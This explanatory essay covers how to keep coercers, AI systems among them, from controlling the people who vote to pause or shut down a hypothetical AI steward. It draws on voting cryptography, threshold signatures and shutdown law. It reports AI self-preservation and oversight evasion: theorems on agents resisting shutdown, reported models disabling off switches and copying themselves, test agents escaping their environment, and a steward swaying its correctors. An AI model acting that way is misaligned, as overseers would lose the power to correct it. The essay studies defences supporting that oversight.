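# Secret ballots for people who correct an AI steward

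## An AI steward, its correctors and those who might coerce them

An AI steward is a hypothetical, very capable AI that manages important affairs on humanity's behalf. It might balance a continent's electricity supply or run the response to a pandemic. It would have wide discretion because people could not review each of its decisions in time.

People who handed over that much would want a way to take it back. A correction is a decision by authorized people to change the steward, pause it, shut it down or dissolve it. Each person entitled to vote on corrections is a corrector, and the correctors who vote on one decision form a panel. Some outsiders would have strong reasons to influence those votes. A coercer is anyone who uses threats or payments to do so, whether a state, a faction or an AI. Human elections usually guard against coercion with the secret ballot, which keeps the coercer from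 learning how each person voted.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tested a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, which closely resembles the steward, against six requirements drawn largely from political theory. One requirement is that the governed can correct the system or shut it down. To meet it, identifiable human institutions must hold the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement and have the abilities needed to use that authority; a working switch is not enough. Rost also argues that the six requirements, which act as separate checks on a central bank or a court, start to fail together when the governing system is far more capable than the people it governs, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. If that is right, a coercer who captures the correctors damages more than one safeguard.

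Dividing the power to correct an AI steward among several people guards against manipulation and misuse, provided that none of them can act alone. Giving the power to one person would be quick and simple, but it would fail as soon as somebody bribed, frightened or deceived that person. A single holder could also pause, for private reasons, a steward that hospitals depend on. The power is usually divided by a k-of-n threshold, which means that at least k of the n correctors on the panel must approve a correction before it takes effect.

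For example, a panel of five correctors might vote on whether to pause the steward, with three approvals needed. If Correctors 1, 2 and 3 approve, the pause goes ahead whatever the other two do. Only approvals count, so a corrector who is ill or unreachable has the same effect as one who votes no.

### Whether a steward would obey

A vote matters only if the steward acts on it, so anyone studying secret ballots has to assume that the steward obeys a valid correction, meaning one that enough correctors approved under the agreed rules. Many researchers dispute this assumption.

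Their doubt begins with the fact that a system can achieve more of almost any objective if it keeps running, so a system that plans well has a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may halt an AI and on what evidence, gathers the formal results. Elliott Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents which meet seemingly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or perversely to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a system trained by reward can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them, and that only some learning algorithms can be made safe in this respect. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that an ordinary scale of utility cannot express the rule that disobeying a shutdown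 order is never permissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer must instead rank the stop command above every other aim.

The practical evidence is thinner. Semafor reported in July 2026 that people had already caught models trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the off switch. But among 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped: a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot kept inserting a political fixation into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The low number is weak reassurance, because the median incident dates from 2024, before most of today's agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that continued operation can be useful to a system as a means to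 something else, but that this depends on the system and its constraints, so it does not follow that every capable AI must resist intervention. Rost treats the matter as an open research question for any system able to resist.

Even if the assumption holds, a steward could obey every valid correction and still have a reason to influence which corrections become valid. Thornley's theorems are about attempts to affect whether the button gets pressed, and when a panel controls the button, pressing it means winning a vote. Applying the theorems to votes is an inference that Thornley did not prove, but it is why the list of possible coercers has to include the steward and other AIs.

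### Who may order an AI stopped today

Current proposals deal with systems far short of a steward. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term Off Switch for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity halt dangerous AI development on demand. They want governments to build it before anyone has decided to use it. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of runaway AI should want it, because the same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. Their switch would act on a whole industry, mainly through its specialized chips, whereas a correction acts on one running system, and pausing that system would immediately disrupt everyone who depends on it.

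Perez comes closer to the steward's case by asking about systems already in operation. The article divides the power to stop a system into four parts: what can physically be interrupted, who has the authority, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. Of forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those apply to systems already in operation (the European Union's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one). The European law requires a stop button on high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to use it. The United States has no AI-specific instrument that gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

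The incident records are weaker evidence of the same gap. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify each case, and in about 80 percent of cases nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of these the missing element was legal authority. The figure of 506 depends on the decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal failure. For physical harms and for AI agents, the missing element was usually technical.

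Two events in the summer of 2026 brought the question to Congress. In June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the models from everyone until it had trained a new safeguard. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

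Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to the sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence. The Secretary could act in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend.

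The bill is not law. It was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu was pressing for passage before the Congress ended. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test. A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, had already stalled in September. The Senate blocked it when Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over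 superintelligence risks* (2026). Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026) identifies Rand Paul as the senator who stopped it.

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, one named official would decide. A coercer would know whom to approach and could see from the official's conduct whether the pressure had worked. A panel that voted in secret would remove that certainty, but it would also make it harder to hold any one person to account.

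### What a coercer has to be able to check

Nobody has studied the coercion of people who correct an AI steward, because no such people exist. The best evidence comes from cryptography, election studies and the theory of committees, and applying it to a steward is an inference. But the basic logic requires only simple arithmetic.

Suppose a corrector thinks the steward should be paused, and a coercer offers her a bribe B to refuse. Let c be what it would cost her, by her own reckoning, to vote against her judgement. The coercer pays with probability p if she refuses and with probability q if she approves. Refusing is then worth pB − c to her and approving is worth qB, so she takes the deal only if

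(p − q) × B > c.

If the coercer can see her vote, he pays her if she refuses and not otherwise. Then p is 1, q is 0, and any bribe larger than c is enough. If he learns nothing about her vote, he has to treat her the same way whether or not she refuses. Then p equals q, the left side is zero, and no bribe is large enough to change her vote.

Between these extremes, the less accurately a coercer can guess the vote, the more he has to offer. Say c is $40,000. A coercer who can see the vote needs to offer slightly more than that. One who guesses right six times in ten pays with probability 0.6 if she refuses and 0.4 if she approves, so he has to offer more than $200,000. If he is right 51 times in a hundred, he has to offer more than $2 million.

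Threats follow the same formula, with the size of the punishment in place of B and with p and q as the chances of punishment after disobedience and after obedience. A coercer who can see the votes never has to carry out a threat that everyone obeys, so he gives up little by making one. But a coercer who has to guess how people voted will sometimes punish those who obeyed, and each such punishment weakens the next person's reason to obey.

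A corrector must be unable to prove how she voted, because if she could, she could sell her vote and a coercer could demand the proof. She must also believe that her ballot is secret, since someone who wrongly thinks the coercer can see her ballot will behave as if he could. Secrecy protects only against threats aimed at individuals, because a coercer who threatens to punish all five correctors if the pause passes doesn't need to know how any one of them voted.

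### Blocking a correction and forcing one through

Coercers may want opposite things. A faction that profits from the steward's present policy wants to block a correction, while a government planning an attack that the steward would help repel wants to force a pause. Blocking a correction and forcing a pause require different numbers of votes.

To force a correction through, a coercer needs k approvals. To block it, he has to leave the other side one short of k. That takes n − k + 1 refusals, because the remaining correctors then number only k − 1. For the panel of five:

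| Approvals needed (k) | Refusals that block the pause | Approvals that force it through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The two figures in each row always add up to n + 1, or six here. Raising the threshold k by one therefore means that a coercer needs one more vote to force a correction and one fewer to block it, so no choice of k protects fully against both. An escalator's red button is at one end of the table, with a threshold of one, because anyone standing beside it can press it. Perez notes that a needless press can itself injure riders. Unanimous consent in the Senate is at the other end, and one objection was enough to stop Kennedy's bill. With a threshold of three of five, in the middle of the table, forcing a correction is as hard as blocking one.

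The table counts all the votes a coercer needs, including those he would have had anyway. If four of the five correctors favour the pause, someone who wants it blocked already has one refusal and must coerce two people. If only three favour it, coercing one is enough. He will seldom know these numbers beforehand, or which correctors hold which view, so he may have to approach more people than he needs, and any of them might report him.

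A coercer needs more votes on a larger panel. With a bare majority as the threshold, a pause needs five approvals on a panel of 9, thirteen on a panel of 25 and fifty-one on a panel of 101, and a coercer needs the same number of votes to block or force it. But a larger panel takes longer to decide. Perez finds existing institutions weakest against catastrophes that unfold too fast for a court or an agency to build a record, and 101 people who must each weigh the evidence before voting would face much the same difficulty.

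## Ballot secrecy, receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

How well a bribe or threat works depends on how much the coercer can learn about the vote. Cryptographers who design voting systems distinguish three properties that limit what a coercer can learn. A system has ballot secrecy if nobody can learn more about a vote than the published result and their own knowledge already imply. It has receipt-freeness if a voter cannot obtain evidence that proves to others how she voted. It has coercion resistance if a voter can disobey a coercer without the coercer being able to tell.

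The properties differ in how much the coercer can do. Ballot secrecy protects a vote from an outsider who studies what the system publishes. Receipt-freeness protects it even if the voter helps the outsider, for money or out of fear. Coercion resistance protects it from a coercer who gives the voter instructions before and while she votes.

### An encrypted vote that the voter can prove

In a typical electronic scheme, the voter's device encrypts her vote with a public key and posts the ciphertext on a bulletin board, a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The device uses a fresh random number in each encryption. Otherwise, anyone could encrypt a "yes" and look for the same ciphertext on the board.

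Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, illustrate ElGamal encryption, a common method, with numbers small enough to check by hand. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, and the public key is 8. In a yes-or-no vote based on their example, a corrector's device picks the random number 3. The first half of her ballot is 5³, which leaves 10. If she votes no, the second half is 8³, which leaves 6. If she votes yes, the device multiplies that 6 by 5, which leaves 7, and the board shows the pair (10, 7).

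With numbers of realistic size, nobody without the private key could tell which vote the pair contains. But suppose the corrector gives the coercer her random number. He checks that 5³ leaves a remainder of 10, which confirms that the number is the one she used, and then he can see that 7 means yes. The encryption is unbroken and the scheme still has ballot secrecy, but it lacks receipt-freeness because the random number is a receipt that proves how she voted.

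### What ballot secrecy exempts

Smyth's short definition of ballot secrecy is that nobody learns a voter's vote. No system that publishes a count can always achieve this, so Keeler and Smyth exempt any vote that someone can deduce from the result and partial knowledge of how people voted.

In their example, a referendum with three voters, Alice, Bob and Mallory, ends with two votes for yes and one for no. If Mallory voted no, she knows that Alice and Bob both voted yes. If she voted yes, she knows only that the other two disagreed, but she can work out Bob's vote if Alice reveals hers. Neither deduction violates ballot secrecy. It would be a violation if Mallory voted yes and then learned Alice's vote without knowing Bob's, because she could not have worked it out from the count.

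Better cryptography cannot remove the exemption, because Mallory needs only the published count and what she already knows. The exemption matters most on small panels. A coercer who knows how four of five correctors voted can work out the fifth vote from the count, but on a panel of 101 the coercer might need to know a hundred votes to be equally sure of the last one.

The formal test of ballot secrecy includes the same exemption. It compares two elections that are identical except that Alice and Bob swap votes, so the count is the same in both. A secret coin flip decides which election takes place. An adversary sees the encrypted ballots, the count and the proof that the count is correct, and has to guess which election took place. The scheme passes if no efficient adversary can guess right noticeably more than half the time. When a panel votes five to nothing, the scheme passes trivially,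 even though the count reveals how all five voted.

The test also assumes that whoever counts the votes behaves properly. A dishonest holder of the private key could decrypt individual ballots, so many schemes split the key among several trustees.

### Orders that need no receipt

*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) points out that a voter in a receipt-free system can pretend to sell her vote, take the money and vote as she likes. But the system can only withhold receipts that it would itself produce. A corrector who votes at home can film her screen, and a coercer can order her to do so. The video proves how she voted unless she could have changed her vote after she stopped filming.

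Juels and colleagues describe three attacks that succeed even without a receipt.

In a forced-abstention attack, the coercer orders the voter to stay away and then checks the list of people who took part. Since an absent corrector counts as a refusal, a coercer who wants to block a correction needs to see only a public list of participants, not the votes.

In a randomization attack, a coercer makes a voter submit randomly composed ballot material. Neither of them learns how she voted, but her own choice is probably lost. If he did this to four correctors who all favoured a pause, and each random ballot was equally likely to be a yes or a no, he would remove two approvals on average.

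In a simulation attack, a coercer takes the voter's private key and votes in her place. Many receipt-free schemes let him check that the key is genuine, so she cannot deceive him with a false one.

Write-in votes create another problem, because a coercer can choose a random string of letters, order a voter to write it in, and then look for it in the published results. A yes-or-no vote on a correction avoids this problem. By the same reasoning, the problem would return if the ballot had space for written reasons and the panel published what the correctors wrote.

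### A test of whether disobedience is safe

In *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance*, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt measure coercion resistance by how safely a voter can disobey. Their definition begins with the most demanding order a coercer can give, which is to hand over complete control. The voter passes him every message from the voting system and sends the system whatever he replies. They call this the dummy strategy. It allows the coercer to vote or abstain on her behalf, or to depart from the normal procedure altogether.

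The system resists coercion if the voter has a counter-strategy, some other way to behave, that meets two conditions:

1. Whatever the coercer does, the voter almost certainly achieves her own goal, such as casting a yes vote.
2. The coercer can hardly tell the difference. Suppose he decides at the end whether she obeyed. The probability that he decides "obeyed" when she did obey may exceed the probability that he decides "obeyed" when she used the counter-strategy by at most δ, a number between 0 and 1.

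They give the example of a coercer who pays $100 if he thinks the voter obeyed and may harm her if he thinks she did not. If δ is 0.8, obeying can raise her chance of being paid by up to 80 percentage points, which gives her a strong reason to obey.

In the formula for bribes, (p − q) × B > c, this δ is an upper limit on p − q. A corrector who can use the counter-strategy and values voting by her own judgement at $40,000 would reject any bribe below $40,000 divided by δ, which is $50,000 if δ is 0.8 and $800,000 if δ is 0.05.

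The number is rarely zero, because the result itself reveals something about how people voted. Juels and colleagues imagine a coercer who orders one voter to abstain and knows that the hundred others will all vote. A total of 101 would show that she had voted, so he only has to threaten to punish her if he sees that total. Coercion resistance always depends on the coercer being uncertain about other people's votes, and he has little uncertainty when the panel has only five members.

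A value of δ also applies only to the goal the analyst has chosen for the coerced voter. In their study of two paper voting systems, Küsters and colleagues chose the goal of voting for a preferred candidate when the coercer demands a vote of some kind. That goal leaves out forced abstention, which those systems cannot prevent because the coercer can see who enters the booth. Anyone choosing a voting system for correctors would need to check whether its δ leaves out forced abstention too.

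Researchers still disagree about how to define coercion resistance. Keeler and Smyth cite a survey by Haines and Smyth that found three of four prominent definitions unsuitable. In an earlier manuscript, Smyth had judged the definition by Küsters and colleagues too strong, but that definition is useful for ranking systems by how well they resist coercion. When Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012) applied it, the Bingo Voting system resisted coercion as well as an ideal system would, and the paper system ThreeBallot did significantly worse.

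### Why better privacy can mean worse coercion resistance

Küsters and colleagues found that a system that hides honest votes better does not always protect coerced voters better, and vice versa.

In ThreeBallot, each voter fills in three slips. She marks her chosen candidate on two of them and every other candidate on one, then takes home a copy of one slip to check against the published slips. In the original version, this copy reveals a good deal about her vote. A later version changed how honest voters fill in the slips so that the copy is statistically independent of the vote. This change brought privacy close to ideal but weakened coercion resistance.

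A simplified variant shows how this happens. Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and every honest voter submits one slip with both marked, one with only her choice marked and one blank. The published slips then reveal only the result, so privacy is ideal. Now a coercer orders a voter to bring home a slip with only B marked. To vote for A anyway, she has to mark only A on both remaining slips, so she submits no blank one. The coercer counts the blank slips, finds one fewer than there are voters and knows she disobeyed.

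For the opposite case, Küsters and colleagues imagine an ideal secret ballot after which half the voters, chosen by coin flips, announce how they voted. Privacy is poor, but a coerced voter can lie in her announcement and hide among the voters who said nothing, so the system resists coercion fairly well. They also prove that a system provides at least as much privacy as coercion resistance, so long as the counter-strategy hides the vote no better than honest voting does. Many proposed systems meet that condition.

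A panel could have the same problem if its software accepts some way of completing a ballot that honest correctors never use. A coercer can then order a corrector to complete the ballot that way and look for it afterwards.

### Three defences and the private moment each one needs

Designers have proposed several ways for a voter to disobey safely. All of them need some moment when the coercer is not watching.

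| Defence | What the corrector does | When she must be free of the coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Fake credentials | Gives him a false key and votes with the real one | At registration, and again while she casts her real ballot |
| Re-voting | Casts the vote he wants and later replaces it | After his last order and before voting closes |
| Nullification | Lets him vote with her key, then has that vote cancelled | While she briefs a helper, and perhaps again to alert the helper |

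Juels and colleagues proposed the use of fake credentials. At registration, each voter receives a credential, a secret value that she attaches to her ballot in encrypted form. The talliers shuffle the ballots and compare each encrypted credential with an encrypted list of valid ones, without learning whose it is. They discard any ballot with a fake credential. A voter under pressure makes up a fake credential for the coercer, who cannot tell it from a real one, and votes with her real credential when she is alone.

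The scheme needs an honest registrar, a registration channel that the coercer cannot tap (such as a meeting in person), an anonymous channel for voting, and a majority of honest talliers. The talliers' work grows with the square of the number of voters, which Juels and colleagues consider a drawback for large elections. This would hardly matter for a panel, since even with 101 correctors the square is only about 10,000. A small panel has a different problem, because the number of discarded ballots is public. A coercer who votes with a false credential and sees exactly one discarded ballot knows it was his. The talliers or others would have to add false ballots of their own to hide it.

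Re-voting is simpler for the voter, because only her last ballot counts and she does not have to lie about a key. But it does not protect her from a coercer who stays until voting closes, and an urgent vote on pausing a steward might be open for only an hour.

Nullification, which lets a voter cancel her ballot after the vote, protects her even when a coercer has all her keys. *Votexx*, by Chaum, Carback and colleagues, proposes a system in which each voter has one key for yes and another for no, and can share copies with trusted helpers, called hedgehogs. She or a helper can cancel the ballot by proving knowledge of the key without disclosing it, and nobody can trace the cancellation to either of them. Nullification cannot change the ballot to the vote she wanted, and Chaum and colleagues conjecture that no system could undo a vote undetectably against a coercer this strong.

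Because of that limit, nullification on a panel that counts only approvals would help against people who want to force a correction but do little against those who want to block one. If a coercer forces a corrector to approve a pause, a helper can cancel the approval. If he forces her to refuse, cancelling the refusal adds no approval, so he still gets what he wanted. A coercer who has her keys could even cancel an approval that she cast freely.

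### Loki and the last-minute coercer

Giustolisi and colleagues designed Loki, a re-voting system published in 2024, to cope with a coercer who stays until the deadline. The voter can vote in private at any time, even before the coercion starts. Each voter has a public record of encrypted ballots, to which a trusted server adds extra ones as camouflage. With every ballot, the voter sends the server a hidden list of the positions of the ballots she cast freely. If the list is wrong, the server treats the ballot as coerced and silently ignores it, so a voter under pressure gives the coercer a wrong list.

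In *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) found that Loki meets neither condition in the definition by Küsters and colleagues.

The coercer can defeat the voter's evasion by guessing her list. In Estonia's 2021 local elections, about 95 percent of online voters cast only one ballot. If the server copies this pattern, as Loki's designers recommend, more than 84 percent of records contain fewer than three ballots, which leaves few possible lists to guess from. Qiao and colleagues calculated that a coercer with time to cast three ballots would succeed at least 80.53 percent of the time, and one with time for a single ballot 26.84 percent. After a correct guess, the server's list no longer matches the voter's, so she cannot easily recover her vote. These percentages come from a model of past voting habits, not an attack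 on a real election, but correctors who normally vote once on each decision would be just as predictable.

The coercer can also check whether a voter obeyed an order to abstain. The server adds at least one camouflage ballot to every record, so if a record contains only one ballot at the end, that ballot came from the server and the voter abstained.

Qiao and colleagues then proved that the weakness extends well beyond Loki, to re-voting systems in which the last valid ballot counts and the voter and the authorities share no secret beforehand. If a later ballot easily replaces an earlier one, the coercer can vote after the voter. If it does not, he can vote before her, and she cannot override his ballot. The proof assumes some technical conditions that the researchers believe all known coercion-resistant designs satisfy.

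The repaired system, CR-Loki, brings back a random secret credential that the voter receives at registration. The server also adds a camouflage ballot at every time step in which the voter casts none. CR-Loki resists coercion, but only if the coercer cannot observe registration and the server issues the credentials honestly. On a panel, correctors would register when they are appointed, so the appointment needs as much protection as the vote.

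### Coercers who do not have to be present

Most of these defences assume that a coercer cannot watch each voter all the time. In *Expanding the Toolbox*, Finogina, Herranz and Rønne show that he may not have to, because other technology can constrain the voter while the coercer is away.

One of their attacks exploits a common check for dishonest voting software. The device encrypts the vote and commits to the result, and the voter then chooses whether to cast that ballot or audit it. An audit reveals the random number used in the encryption, and the voter then makes a fresh ballot. The coercer tells her to post each commitment on the Bitcoin blockchain before she chooses. She must audit the ballot and publish the random number if the next block starts with a 0, and cast the ballot if it starts with a 1. She cannot predict the block, so a ballot that defies him has an even chance of being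 exposed. He can raise that chance to 90 percent with a stricter rule, but each voter then needs about ten attempts.

In Civitas, a descendant of the scheme by Juels and colleagues, a voter needs her own secret key to make convincing fake credentials. Before registration, the coercer can give her a ready-made public key and keep the matching secret key from her, for instance behind a time lock (a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing time to solve) or inside a tamper-proof device. She can register and vote with that public key, but she cannot make convincing fakes. The tamper-proof device can also record everything she does, and the coercer can inspect the record after the election.

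Some designs hold up better. Finogina and colleagues know of no way to use blockchains and time locks against certain modified versions of the checks they studied. *VoteXX*, a 2023 version of the nullification proposal by Chaum, Carback and colleagues, responds to the hardware problem with a test at registration that is likely to catch a voter who can use her key without fully knowing it. Finogina and colleagues propose new definitions of receipt-freeness and coercion resistance that take these tools into account. They worry most that one coercer could now control many voters cheaply. A panel of correctors is small enough to watch in person, so the greater danger for them is that a coercer on another continent, or an AI with no physical presence, could control them too.

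### Correctors under continuous watch

A coercer would have far more reason to watch a few correctors with power over an AI steward than to watch ordinary voters. Juels and colleagues exclude continuous watching from their model, although they note that fake keys and re-voting may help against a coercer who only sometimes looks over the voter's shoulder. If a coercer sees everything a corrector does and knows everything she knows, no remote system can tell the two apart, so receipt-freeness and coercion resistance both fail for her, whatever encryption the panel uses.

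When a coercer watches a corrector vote, ballot secrecy holds only in the narrow sense that the system publishes nothing linking a name to a vote. This still protects correctors whom nobody is watching, but it doesn't help the watched corrector, because the coercer saw her vote before the device encrypted it. But each vote he sees lets him infer more from the count about the votes he didn't see. If he watches four of five correctors, he can work out the fifth vote.

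A corrector who had a private moment before the surveillance began might keep some protection. She could give a helper her keys and agree on a rule the helper could follow without further signals from her, such as cancelling any approval she appears to cast before a certain date. This could stop a forced approval, but it could not restore an approval that the coercer had prevented.

The older solution is to require people to vote in private. The Australian colonies introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856, with identical papers and isolated booths, so that even voters who had been followed to the door marked their papers alone. A panel could likewise require correctors to vote one at a time in a guarded room, without phones or other devices. Since the steward might itself coerce correctors, the panel would have to deny it access to the room's cameras, locks and network. Correctors would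 also have to live close enough to reach the room in an emergency, which would make them easier for a coercer to find.

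## Threshold approvals that hide who approved

Even correctors who vote in a guarded room have to send their decision to the steward, and the steward has to be able to tell a genuine order from a forgery. It can do this with digital signatures, by storing a public key and obeying only corrections signed with the matching private key. Anyone who held the whole private key could pause the steward alone, so each corrector holds only a share of it. Any k of them can sign an order together, but no fewer.

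### Splitting a key into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a random polynomial of that degree whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each participant its value at one other point.

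Take the panel of five with a threshold of three, and let the secret be 7. All arithmetic again keeps only the remainder after division by 23, a prime that has to be larger than both the secret and the number of correctors. Two random coefficients, 6 and 2, give the parabola

q(x) = 7 + 6x + 2x²

and the five shares are its values at 1 to 5:

| Corrector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
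| Share | 15 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 18 |

Correctors 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by computing 3 × 15 − 3 × 4 + 20. The result is 53, and dividing it by 23 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the secret. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 come from solving for the parabola's value at zero, and they depend only on which correctors take part. Any other three correctors would use different multipliers and also get 7.

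Correctors 1 and 2 cannot do this by themselves. They can work out that 3 × 15 − 3 × 4 leaves 10 modulo 23, so the secret must be 10 plus Corrector 3's share. That share could be any of 23 numbers, and each would give a different secret, so all 23 secrets remain equally likely. More computing power would not help them, which matters if the coercer might be a very capable AI.

A three-of-five panel can lose two shares and still act, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about the key. Shamir also describes a way to renew the shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new random curve with the same value at zero. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so if the panel renewed its shares every year, a coercer who obtained one share a year would never have three that could be combined.

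The scheme is vulnerable when the correctors use the key. Shamir imagines a company whose executives carry shares of the signing key on magnetic cards. A machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. If a panel signed corrections this way, anyone who had tampered with the machine could copy the key before it was destroyed and then sign corrections without the panel.

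### Signing without rebuilding the key

In a threshold signature scheme, the correctors produce the signature together without anyone ever assembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such scheme in enough detail for programmers to build it.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures. A single signer with private key s makes one by picking a random number r and publishing a value derived from it. The signer hashes that value with the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge, and then computes r + c × s. Anyone can check the result with the public key, but it does not reveal s, because nobody else knows r.

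The calculation only adds and multiplies, so several people can do it in parts. Suppose the challenge is 2 and Correctors 1, 2 and 3 pick the random numbers 5, 9 and 11. Each of them multiplies her share by the same multiplier as before and by the challenge, then adds her random number:

- Corrector 1 computes 5 + 2 × 3 × 15, which leaves 3.
- Corrector 2 computes 9 − 2 × 3 × 4, which leaves 8.
- Corrector 3 computes 11 + 2 × 20, which leaves 5.

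The three answers add up to 16. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 25 (the sum of 5, 9 and 11) would have computed 25 + 2 × 7 = 39, which also leaves a remainder of 16. The signature is therefore the same, although none of the three ever knew that the key was 7.

The real scheme uses numbers of more than 70 digits. It also gives each signer a second random number, which blocks a known way of forging signatures. Signing takes two rounds. In the first, each signer sends a coordinator her commitments, the public values derived from her random numbers. In the second, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments, and each signer checks that she is on the list and returns her part of the signature. The coordinator adds up the parts and publishes the result.

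The finished signature looks exactly like one person's. The steward can tell from it that at least three correctors approved the pause, but not which three, or whether the other two would also have approved. Only a threshold of five out of five would reveal this, because every corrector would then have to approve.

### Private, accountable and traceable signatures

Some organisations want to know who signed. Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, give the example of a bank that requires three of five executives to approve a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank wants to know which three approved it. An accountable threshold signature identifies all of them. In the simplest version, each executive has her own key and the final signature consists of three ordinary signatures, a method widely used for Bitcoin. A private threshold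 signature hides both the signers and the number of approvals required.

An accountable signature on a pause would hand a coercer a public list of people to punish. A private one would leave no way to investigate a corrupt pause. Boneh and Komlo's hybrid, TAPS (short for threshold, accountable and private signature), looks private to the public, but whoever holds a secret tracing key can find out who signed. Besides the signers, it involves a combiner, who assembles the signature, and a tracer, who holds the tracing key. On a panel of correctors it would work like this:

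1. **Key generation.** A setup procedure gives each corrector a signing key, gives the combiner and the tracer a secret key each, and publishes one public key.
2. **Signing.** Every corrector who approves the pause signs the order with her own key and sends this signature share to the combiner.
3. **Combining.** When k shares have arrived, the combiner joins them into an accountable signature and encrypts it so that only the tracing key can open it. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that the encrypted contents are valid without revealing them, and signs the whole package.
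4. **Verification.** The steward checks the proof and the combiner's signature, then pauses. It learns that enough correctors approved but sees no names.
5. **Tracing.** If someone later suspects corruption, the tracer decrypts the contents and reads the names of the k signers.

Boneh and Komlo prove, under standard assumptions, that corrupt signers cannot produce a valid signature that traces to an innocent colleague. They also explain why the combiner should not just keep a log of who signed, because corrupt signers could persuade the combiner to leave them out or delete the entry afterwards. In TAPS the encrypted names are part of the signature, so the tracing key can stay in a "safety deposit box" until someone needs it.

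Signatures are fairly small for a small panel. In one of the two efficient versions, a signature from a panel of five contains about 24 values, which is less than a kilobyte at usual sizes.

Boneh and Komlo also sketch a weaker form of tracing, in which the key holder can only test whether a particular group of people made a signature. This would limit what the key holder could learn about a large panel, but a panel of five has only ten possible groups of three. The key holder could test them all, as Boneh and Komlo note for small groups in general.

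### Who still sees the approvals

The privacy of a threshold signature concerns the finished signature. Several people can learn more while the correctors are making it.

| Observer | Private signature | Accountable signature | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who reads the signature | No names | Names of the signers | No names |
| The combiner | Names | Names | Names |
| The holder of a tracing key | No such key exists | Needs no key | Names |
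| Anyone who sees which correctors send shares | Names | Names | Names |

The combiner has to know whose shares to join, and TAPS relies on it to keep that secret. If the combiner's key leaks, the thief could learn who approved a correction but could not forge one. FROST can run without a coordinator, but then every participant sends messages to all the others, so more people see who took part.

Fellow signers often learn who approved, too. In FROST, each of them receives the list of commitments, which shows who is taking part. That list could also serve as a receipt, because FROST computes the first half of the signature from the message, the public key and the list. Anyone who obtains the list can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published signature. A corrector who sold her approval could show the buyer her copy, which would also expose her two colleagues. This is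 an inference from the formulas, since Connolly and colleagues did not design FROST for voting.

TAPS has a similar gap. The correctors who made a signature may be able to recognise it later from the random numbers they used. Boneh and Komlo suggest that the combiner could prevent this by mixing in its own random value, but they leave the details to future work.

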